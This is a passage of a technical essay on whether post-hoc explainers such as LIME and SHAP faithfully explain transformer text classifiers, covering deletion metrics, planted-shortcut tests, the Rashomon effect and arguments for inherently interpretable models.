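| Explainer's scores for the transformer and a logistic regression trained to imitate it | Whether any sum of n-gram weights could match |

The imitation model in the last row is trained on the transformer's log-odds instead of the original labels. If it agrees with the transformer's attributions much better than the ordinary logistic regression does, the transformer and the logistic regression disagree mainly because they learned different weights. If it agrees no better, they probably disagree because a sum of n-grams cannot express what the transformer does. If context is the main cause, agreement should also rise from single words to n-grams and pair terms. If paraphrase is the main cause, agreement should rise when synonyms count as matches.

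The global comparison should average each word's attribution over the reviews that contain it, using the same reviews for both models. A second ranking could average over all reviews, with shuffled effects giving the level of agreement expected by chance.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP on the transformer would also be a useful yardstick, since two explainers of one model often disagree. *PLEX* (2025) proposes an explainer that doesn't alter the text. In an emotion-detection task, its top word matched LIME's nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap fell to about 50% for the top three words. A sparse model that shared half of its top three words with a transformer's LIME explanation would therefore agree with LIME about as well as a second explainer of the same transformer.

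On one A100 graphics processor, Leemann and colleagues needed 3.9 seconds for a LIME explanation of a six-layer BERT model and 11.6 seconds for a SHAP explanation, using 5,000 altered texts for each explanation. At that speed, explaining 500 reviews with both methods, for five copies of the transformer and two explainer seeds, would take only about 22 hours.

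## How to test an explanation against the transformer itself

A sparse model is only an indirect reference for a transformer. A researcher can test an explanation more directly by changing the text and checking whether the transformer's output changes as the explanation implies. They can also control the training data so that they know in advance at least one word the transformer relies on.

### Deleting the top words, or keeping only them

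If an explanation names the right words, deleting them should lower the transformer's confidence, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these expectations into two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the transformer gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the k words that the explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

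sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The second name is confusing, since a low score means that the words are sufficient.

In the first section, the transformer gave "entirely predictable and lacks energy" a 95% probability of being negative. SHAP's top two words were "lacks" and "energy", while the logistic regression's were "predictable" and "lacks". The next table tests both pairs on the transformer. The transformer's outputs for the shortened texts are invented, but the SHAP scores in the first section are the exact Shapley values for those outputs.

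| Words tested | Probability of negative without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability of negative with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lacks, energy (SHAP) | 60% | 0.35 | 91% | 0.04 |
| predictable, lacks (logistic regression) | 38% | 0.57 | 69% | 0.26 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 67% | 0.28 | 56% | 0.39 |

SHAP's pair scores better on sufficiency, but the logistic regression's pair scores better on comprehensiveness, even though SHAP is exact here and the logistic regression is a different model. Deleting "predictable" and "lacks" lowers the label's probability in two ways. It removes evidence for the label, and it leaves "energy" on its own, which this transformer treats as praise and so counts against the label. Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore reverse a conclusion.

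The scores cannot conflict like this for a logistic regression over single words with presence features. Deleting the k words that contribute most towards the label always causes the largest fall in confidence, and keeping only those words always preserves the most confidence. The exact contributions therefore get the best possible result on both scores. On the infidelity metric, however, SHAP scored better than the exact contributions in Naylor and colleagues' test. Running the deletion test on a sparse model first is an easy way to find mistakes in the code.

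DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens so that the result doesn't depend on one value of k. They also report results for words scored at random. On film reviews, with a classifier that combined BERT and an LSTM, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.142 for a gradient method, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. However, LIME was only slightly better than random at finding the words that human annotators had marked (0.280 against 0.259), so it would have looked nearly useless if judged by the annotations alone. Attention was much better at finding those words (0.417).

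### Comparisons of explainers on transformers

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made a broad early comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds on each of three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and classifying the sentiment of tweets. They masked words in steps of 10% up to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means performance fell faster, so the explainer had found more important words.

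| Explainer for BERT | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient × input, vector length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random subsets of words, so it is close to SHAP. The gradient methods measure how much the output changes when each token's vector changes slightly. This gives hundreds of numbers per token, which have to be reduced to one. Taking the length of the vector these numbers form gave the best results on two tasks, while averaging them was no better than random. How the numbers were combined mattered more than the choice between gradients and LIME.

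Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful and that LIME and Shapley sampling are considerably less so. Their results on film reviews don't support such a firm ranking. No explainer clearly beat random scores. The test set had only 199 reviews, and LIME's result had a standard deviation of 13.7 across seeds. The reviews also averaged 835 tokens, more than the 512 that BERT can read. For sentence pairs, the Shapley and random results are identical, including their standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

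Later comparisons rank the methods differently. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) found that removing LIME's top tokens consistently changed predictions more than removing those of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the text. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight explainers on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in the network's internal activations back to the input, had the best overall faithfulness scores, and Partition SHAP agreed best with human annotations. In *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025), LIME and SHAP also matched the words marked by three machine learning experts more closely than Integrated Gradients did. These two comparisons with human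 annotations measure plausibility, so they do not contradict Atanasova and colleagues' finding on faithfulness.

The audit *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) tested explainers on a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 100 texts. LIME, KernelSHAP and a new SHAP variant all did better on deletion and sufficiency than random scores or leave-one-out, which deletes each word once and records the change. The ranking of the three methods depended on the measure. On a medical triage task, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness (2.77 in log-odds, against 2.46 for KernelSHAP), but KernelSHAP had better sufficiency (−0.108 against −0.096). The negative values mean the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the full text.

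LIME and SHAP also have a built-in advantage in these tests because they calculate their scores from outputs on shortened texts, and the tests measure how well those scores predict such outputs. Gradient methods don't use shortened texts. A high deletion score shows that an explainer predicts the effect of removing words, which may not be what the user wants to know.

### The objection that shortened texts are unlike the training data

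Because fine-tuning normally uses complete texts, a fall in confidence after deletion could reflect lost evidence or merely an unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to label single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation depends on BERT's output for a lone mask token. The training data never contained one, so this output depends largely on the random seed and other settings. Hase and colleagues accept that the change in output is real for that model, but they object that users expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and this one partly reflects the seed and settings instead.

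The size of the problem depends on how a program removes words. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or stopped the network's attention from reaching them. Cutting tokens out of the text, as LIME does by default, reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 points more for RoBERTa on film-review sentences. Replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros reduced it by up to 10.5 points more for BERT.

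One test, known as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), involves retraining the model. A researcher masks the supposedly important words throughout the dataset, trains a new model on the masked texts and checks whether it is less accurate than one trained with random words masked. Because the new model was trained on masked texts, unfamiliarity with them can no longer explain a drop in accuracy.

This test can undervalue a correct explanation when the evidence is redundant. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If an explainer correctly reports that the model relied on "great", masking that word barely reduces the retrained model's performance, because the model can use "liked" instead. The paper's version of the test, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the words, retrains, explains the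 new model and then masks the next tenth. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should score highly and be masked too. Under Recursive ROAR, no explainer was consistently best across eight datasets and two kinds of model.

The study did not test SHAP because doing so would have taken too much computation. LIME has the same problem, because a researcher would have to explain the whole training set again at every masking level. Retraining also means that the test applies to a series of new models instead of the one the user wanted to understand.

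Another approach is to train a single model to handle missing words from the start. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets in their main results, for example from 33.9 to 22.1 percentage points on a fact-checking task.

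Hase and colleagues take such changes as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores. They are probably partly right, but a model trained to label texts from a twentieth of their words may also have learned to use redundant evidence, in which case deleting a few words really does affect its predictions less.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, refine this approach. They mask a random share of tokens, from none to all, in half of the examples in each training batch. They then use a statistical test to check whether the network's internal values for a masked text resemble those for its training data. Across 16 datasets, explainers that work by masking were generally more faithful than gradient methods on these models. Their method suits someone about to train a classifier, but it cannot test one already in use.

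Dhaini and colleagues compute "soft" scores by randomly blanking out parts of each token's representation, depending on the token's importance score, rather than removing whole tokens. The transformer therefore still receives some information about every word. This disrupts the model less but makes the altered text harder to interpret.

### Planting the evidence

A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding what the transformer will rely on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for BERT on film-review sentences, IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or not. They copied some of the training texts, inserted special tokens into the copies and set each copy's label by a rule, which made the dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules:

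- One token: the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the last two rules, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that BERT could not reliably predict the label from one token alone.

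They then confirmed that BERT used the rule. Its accuracy on new texts with planted tokens was at least 99.7%. A BERT model trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label. A faithful explanation should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The next table shows the share of planted tokens ranked in the top one or two places, depending on the rule's size. Each cell gives the results for film-review sentences, IMDb and toxic comments, in that order.

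| Explainer for BERT | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.44 / 0.51 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |

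With enough samples, LIME almost always found a single decisive token, but it was much less reliable when two tokens mattered together. A score of 0.5 on a two-token rule can mean that it always found one token and always missed the other. LIME may miss a token because its scores can be positive or negative. In the "not good" example, "good" got a slightly positive SHAP score although the phrase was negative, and a planted token could be ranked too low in LIME for the same reason. The length of a gradient vector is never negative, so ranking tokens by it avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which label a token supports.

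Replacing removed words with BERT's "unknown" token usually gave LIME better results than using the mask token, and erasing the words was worse on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT had seen the unknown token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. The experiments used one trained model per setting and did not include SHAP.

Bastings and colleagues also tried planted tokens that contradicted a review's original label, and the results were very similar. This test addresses the concern that a review's own words might support the planted label and give BERT other grounds for its prediction.

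Invented tokens that always determine the label are easier to detect than most real shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead planted actors' names in IMDb reviews and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews' sentiment. One actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the names were in only 0.3% of the training set, inserting the "bad" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. In a model where each planted name occurred in 0.1% of reviews, an actor with 80% of appearances in one class still lowered accuracy by about four points.

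Eshuijs and colleagues compared each explainer's scores for the planted "bad" name with its scores for a random name in the same 1,000 positive reviews. LIME separated the two names better than Integrated Gradients did, and about as well as their own method, which traces the scores through individual attention heads. Their method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which helps when the right cutoff is unknown. This test is easier than requiring an explainer to rank the planted word first, and it suits a transformer that uses the name alongside other evidence. The comparison did not include SHAP either.

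Both studies show whether an explainer can find a known shortcut. As Madsen, Meade and colleagues point out, a model may behave very differently on texts without the shortcut, so finding it does not guarantee that the explainer will explain an ordinary review accurately.

### The habits of an explainer

An explainer may also be biased towards certain tokens, such as punctuation, or certain positions, such as the start of a text. To test for this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random so that there was nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent design, on this data with ten seeds each, then recorded which token each of six explainers ranked first. An unbiased explainer's top-ranked tokens should be spread evenly over the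 20 positions.

Three comparisons help separate the possible sources of a preference. Differences between seeds show how much chance in training matters. The distance from an even spread shows the total preference, which combines any preference from the model with any from the explainer. Differences between explainers applied to the same trained models suggest that the explainers contribute, because a preference that came only from the model should appear in every explainer's results.

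The following table averages the total preference over the three artificial datasets. A value of 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum.

| Explainer | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

LIME and Partition SHAP had similar position preferences on BERT, but Partition SHAP's was much stronger on ModernBERT. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position preference and differed most from the other explainers. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explainer that differs from the rest is more likely to be biased. The evidence is partly circular, because if most explainers are close to an even spread across positions, any explainer far from an even spread will also differ from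 most of the others. A model with random labels may also have real biases of its own, which a faithful explainer should reflect.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal that the plain gradient strongly favored some tokens over others. Both scores were close to zero for every explainer because the models had learned nothing that deleting a token could remove.

In a second experiment, models had to recognise whether a text described causes and effects. Each text consisted of three real sentences of the same class, which Kamp and colleagues tested in all six orders. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, it appears equally often in each position, so each position should receive a third of the top scores. Explanations of BERT gave the last sentence the top score more often than that, especially in texts without causal content. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the position preference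 was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

This matters for a comparison with sparse models, which ignore position. A researcher could reorder the sentences in each test review and explain the transformer again. Any change in SHAP's scores would show how much of the mismatch comes from position, though not whether the transformer or SHAP is responsible.

### Planting the same word in both models

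Researchers can also plant evidence to compare different models against a known answer. Bastings et al. and Eshuijs et al. trained only neural networks on their altered data, but a researcher could train a sparse model on the same texts and confirm that both models use the same decisive word.

Both ways of splitting text have to keep the planted word. Scikit-learn's default splitter drops punctuation and one-character words, so it would discard "#0". An invented word such as "zorvex" gets its own column in the n-gram table, and an explainer that uses whole words as units can score it in the transformer's input.

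In the logistic regression, the weight of "zorvex" directly measures how much the model relies on it. For the transformer, the researcher inserts "zorvex" into new reviews and measures the average change in log-odds, then repeats this with a meaningless word that was not in the training data. If only "zorvex" has a large effect, both models rely on it, and it should be near the top of both explanations.

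Suppose "zorvex" contributes most to the logistic regression's prediction in all 100 test reviews. SHAP ranks the word first in 99 of them when applied to that model, but in only 80 when applied to the transformer. If replacing "zorvex" with a neutral word reverses the transformer's label in 15 of the remaining 20 reviews, SHAP ranked a decisive word too low in those 15. In the other five, the rest of the review may have been enough to produce the same label.

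More complex rules make the models differ in ways that are known in advance. Each feature of the sparse models in the table indicates whether a particular word is present.

| Planted rule | Logistic regression | EBM with pair terms | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word gives the label | Can learn it | Can learn it | Can learn it |
| The word counts only if a second word is present | Can only approximate it | Can learn it with pair terms | Can learn it |
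| The order of two words gives the label | Cannot learn it | Cannot learn it | Can learn it |

Neither sparse model can learn the last rule, because the two word orders produce identical features. If the transformer follows the rule and SHAP ranks both words at the top, SHAP's explanation should disagree with the sparse model's. An agreement score that stayed high would suggest that the measure was missing a real difference.

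A word that always determines the label is an easy case, so high agreement on it is only weak evidence of agreement on ordinary words like "predictable". Planting weaker evidence, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names, would make the test more realistic. The researcher could vary how often the word occurs and how reliably it predicts the label, and record when each model starts to rely on it. At some frequencies, the transformer may depend on the word while the penalty on large weights keeps the word's weight small in the logistic regression. Their explanations should then differ, even though both models were trained on the same data.

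## What disagreement implies for trusting an explanation

A mismatch between a transformer's SHAP scores and a logistic regression's word list can look like proof that SHAP is wrong about the transformer. For the film review "entirely predictable and lacks energy", the argument would go like this:

1. The logistic regression's explanation is exact, and its top word is "predictable".
2. The transformer does the same task and also labels the review negative.
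3. SHAP's explanation of the transformer puts "lacks" first and "predictable" third.
4. Therefore SHAP's explanation of the transformer is wrong.

The conclusion is false in this example because each list is exact for its own model. A conclusion about the transformer requires the further premise that two models that solve the same task use the same evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar premise behind many published tests of faithfulness. They call it the Model Assumption, which says that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, an explainer that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would be unfaithful. They state the assumption so that others can debate it, and do not defend it. Even if it were true, explanations of a sparse model and a transformer could differ and still be faithful,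 because the two models don't make the same predictions. In Shanto and colleagues' test on IMDb, the gap in accuracy alone means that logistic regression and RoBERTa gave different labels to at least 4% of the reviews.

The same premise caused a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in this data, so the linear model could use race to imitate a score that never uses it directly. The linear model therefore can't show whether COMPAS itself depends on race.

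### Equally accurate models can rely on different words

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the Rashomon effect its name in 2001. According to Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Breiman used it as an argument against reading a model as a description of nature, since two statisticians could each fit the same data well and draw different conclusions. Researchers now define a Rashomon set, which contains every model f with

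L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where L(f) is the model's error, L* is the error of the best model and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose "predictable" and "formulaic" always occur together in the training reviews. The table shows four invented models that fit those reviews equally well, and each model's predicted probability that a review is positive. No other words affect these probabilities.

| Model | Effect on the log-odds | Both words | Only "predictable" | Only "formulaic" |
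|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression A | −2 for "predictable" | 12% | 12% | 50% |
| Regression B | −2 for "formulaic" | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| Regression C | −1 for each word | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Transformer | −2 if either word is present | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Regressions A and B give the same label to a review with both words, but their exact explanations have no word in common. The argument from disagreement implies that both explanations are wrong, but both are correct by construction. The models also really differ, because they give different labels to a new review with only one of the words.

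Bogaert and colleagues give an example from their retrained French transformers. For a news article about a parliamentary motion, the explanations of two models highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks. The explanation of a third, which differed only in its random seed, highlighted nouns for political actors, such as "parties" and "government". The most influential tokens for the logistic regression over textual features were quotation marks and verbs. All four models labelled the article correctly.

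Studies differ on how much explanations vary between equivalent text models. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared models that made identical predictions, differing only in their random starting weights, and found that the explanations ranked features differently. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that random starting weights had only a limited effect on explanations, though the effect was larger for longer sentences. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences of IMDb reviews instead of words. In 53% of cases, SHAP selected exactly the same top quarter of sentences for two equivalent BERT models. Exact agreement is easier when few sentences are selected, and the top quarter of a ten-sentence review is only two or three sentences.

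The number of good models does not determine how much their explanations differ. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on tabular and image data. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights usually produced fewer networks with close to the best accuracy than varying the order of the training data. But the networks with different starting weights often disagreed more in their predictions, and their top features generally overlapped less even when they predicted the same class. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap is not conclusive evidence that two networks work differently.

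A logistic regression over n-grams often isn't accurate enough to belong to the transformer's Rashomon set. On IMDb, for example, a tolerance of one percentage point would exclude it. This weakens the argument from disagreement further, because the transformer must get its extra accuracy from something the logistic regression misses.

Disagreement counts against an explanation when there is separate evidence that both models rely on the same word, as when a planted word decides the label. Some tasks also leave models less room to rely on different evidence. Loncour and colleagues compared retrained transformers on two tasks, separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and separating news articles from opinion articles. They suggest that explanations vary less on the abstracts because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. Disagreement on the abstracts would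 therefore give more reason to doubt an explanation than the same disagreement on the articles.

### Why matching words do not prove faithfulness

Conversely, an explanation can name the same words as the sparse logistic regression and still not be faithful to the transformer. Suppose a programming mistake passes the logistic regression to SHAP instead of the transformer. SHAP then returns the logistic regression's contributions, so the two lists agree perfectly even though SHAP never ran the transformer.

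Two accurate explanations can also match when the models work differently. In the review with both words, SHAP gives the transformer in the table −1 for "predictable" and −1 for "formulaic", because whichever word is added first gets the full −2, the other gets 0, and SHAP averages over both orders. Regression C has the same contributions, but deleting one word raises its probability from 12% to 27% and leaves the transformer's unchanged.

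Two explainers of the same transformer can also agree because they share a flaw. If LIME and SHAP both delete words from "not only good", both will give "only" a large score, even though it does not have one in the model's own list. Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between explainers as a sign of faithfulness, but warn that some methods correlate by design.

Good faithfulness scores also don't guarantee that explanations agree. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations of its own predictions with those from LIME and a method that removes one word at a time. The explanations had similar faithfulness scores but disagreed strongly about which words mattered. The tests may have been too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones, or all the explanations may have been mediocre.

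Agreement is stronger evidence when the word both methods select is surprising. An explainer that only picked out emotional words would often rank "boring" highly, whether or not the classifier used it. But an explainer would be unlikely to select "Posting", the message-header word in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, unless the classifier used it.

### How data scientists handle disagreement

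Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used post-hoc explainers at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features (21 people), gave the top features opposite signs (19) or ranked them differently (18). Twenty-four thought scores from different methods were not comparable.

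To measure disagreement on text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM network to sort news texts into four topics. They explained 7,600 test texts with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, and compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of explainers, fewer than a tenth of the top positions held the same word. This measure is strict, since moving every word in one list down a place would reduce the agreement to zero, but random lists would match in only about 2% of positions. Across the rankings of all the words, LIME's correlations with the other methods were mostly 0.4–0.6 and KernelSHAP's were mostly 0.2–0.4.

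Sampling error probably explains little of this disagreement, because using more than 500 altered texts barely changed the LIME and KernelSHAP scores. The number of features may matter more, since the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.90 on images, where they scored large patches instead of words. None of these tests used a text transformer.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. On the COMPAS data, for example, the plain gradient consistently disagreed with gradient × input, including for a logistic regression. For that model, the plain gradient ranks features by their weights, while gradient × input ranks them by weight times value. The plain gradient also agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. For a logistic regression, both methods rank features by the same weights, so their agreement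 adds no independent support for either explanation.

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations of a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0%. In 33% of cases, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. In another 23%, they said LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data. None of these reasons involves testing the explanation on the network.

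Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline finding that 86% lacked a principled method refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, propose changing the model instead of choosing between explainers. During training, they minimise

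(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explainers,

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The disagreement term falls as the two explainers' scores and rankings become more correlated.

They tested this on small neural networks for three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, using the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as explainers. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that both explainers ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not part of the training, rose from 56% to 79%. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs, so LIME and SmoothGrad had at first agreed only slightly more than chance. Accuracy fell as λ rose, but stayed above that of a linear model on all three datasets.

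Agreement between two explanations is much weaker evidence that they are accurate if they were trained to agree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both are accurate, and that they agree 80% of the time when they are accurate and 20% of the time when they are not. Seeing them agree then raises the chance that they are accurate to 80%. If training makes them agree 95% of the time whether or not they are accurate, seeing them agree leaves that chance at 50%.

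The training might still make explanations more accurate by making the model simpler. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks became closer to linear, and LIME and SHAP differ less on linear models. Linearity doesn't fully explain the improved agreement, though, because a penalty on large weights also made the networks more linear but hardly improved agreement.

They also checked whether the explainers had started to agree on meaningless scores. After they added random features to the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8% of predictions by ordinary networks and 9.1% of those by the specially trained networks. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. The explainers could still detect useless features, but this does not show that they ranked the useful ones correctly. For a text transformer, one would have to repeat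 the deletion and planted-word tests after training, and a good result would apply only to the new model, not to the one whose explanations conflicted.

### Using a model that needs no explainer

Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. Rudin mainly argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If explanations match the model in 90% of cases, users can't tell whether a given explanation belongs to the other 10%.

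This argument works best against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A SHAP explanation can give the exact Shapley values for one prediction without reproducing the model. But Rudin also objects that a correct explanation can leave out too much. In one example, heat maps of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky and that it shows a flute look almost the same, so knowing which parts of the image mattered does not explain the label. Similarly, SHAP scores of −1 each for "predictable" and "formulaic" cannot show whether the prediction requires both words or only one.

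Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

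The claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables with meaningful features, not raw text. Rudin later distinguished noisy problems, where the same input can have different outcomes, from problems with a fixed answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. In noisy problems, many models perform about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin treats language as a problem with fixed answers and accepts that complex neural networks dominate it.

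Most film reviews are clearly positive or negative, and transformers label them more accurately than logistic regression does. Admission notes leave much more doubt about whether a patient will die, and in Naylor and colleagues' test on hospital notes, logistic regression had an AUROC only 2.5 points below the transformer's. When the stakes are high, even a small gap can mean serious additional errors, which have to be weighed against the benefit of logistic regression's exact explanations.

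Another reply to Rudin is that a sparse text model may be too large to read. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and a model may have 10,000 n-grams. A short list of the largest contributions can still explain a single prediction, but it may mislead. Suppose a review's ten largest contributions add up to +0.6 and the other 140 to −1.1. The model labels the review negative, although the ten listed contributions suggest a positive label. A program should therefore show the sum of the remaining contributions next to the top ten.

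### Building interpretability into a language model

Recent work tries to avoid the choice between an accurate model and an interpretable one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They argue that ordinary training does nothing to make a model respond sensibly when an explainer hides words, so post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. Even a faithful explanation, they add, describes only the model that training happened to produce.

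Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, so incomplete text is a normal input for it. To score a token, the program masks it and measures how much the output changes. The model also splits each output score into a remainder and contributions from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "sports" or "politics". The contributions and remainder add up exactly to the score, like the terms of an EBM. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2–16 times as much computing power.

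Training on masked text makes the measured effects more meaningful but does not solve the problem of redundant words. If either "predictable" or "formulaic" is enough for a negative label, masking each word separately gives both a score of zero. The exact sum also starts from the concepts, and a large neural network still determines how strongly each one applies. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept labelled "sports" might contain hidden information about gender, and they do not claim that the whole model is understandable. Gao and colleagues similarly note that letting some information bypass the concepts makes a model more capable, but its explanation then matches its computation less closely.

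A fixed list of concepts would make it easier to compare explanations from different training runs. But the runs could still rely on different concepts from the list, or on the same concepts to different degrees, so the Rashomon effect could remain.

### What the explanation is for

An auditor who needs to know what the deployed transformer does cannot safely examine a retrained copy instead. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned language models to recognise toxic comments, using different random seeds. For one large model, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of fairness ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. That range was wide enough to place some copies among the fairest and others among the least fair. An auditor who examined one copy could therefore approve another that was much less fair.

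Faithfulness tests have a similar limit, because a good result for one transformer does not carry over to another with the same accuracy. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that established tests typically evaluate a single model or require known answers or artificial benchmarks. The auditor should test the deployed model by changing words in its input, and can use LIME, SHAP and the sparse model to choose the words.

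Someone studying the reviews themselves does not need a faithful explanation of any particular model. Rudin recommends measuring the importance of features without relying on a single model, and counting how often a word occurs with each label is a simple way to do this. A transformer's explanations can still suggest what to look for. Bogaert and colleagues turned patterns in their transformer's explanations into new features for the logistic regression. This made it more accurate, though still less accurate than the transformers. The improvement showed that the features were useful, whether or not the explanations were faithful.

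A mismatch between the two word lists helps when the aim is to find shortcuts, because it adds words to investigate. Checking a false alarm may take a few minutes, while a missed shortcut could remain in the deployed classifier. A developer should therefore test suspicious words from both lists by inserting them into new texts and recording the transformer's output. Neither list can rule out shortcuts completely. For example, if the absence of a word marks a class, LIME and masked-text SHAP have no word in the text to highlight.

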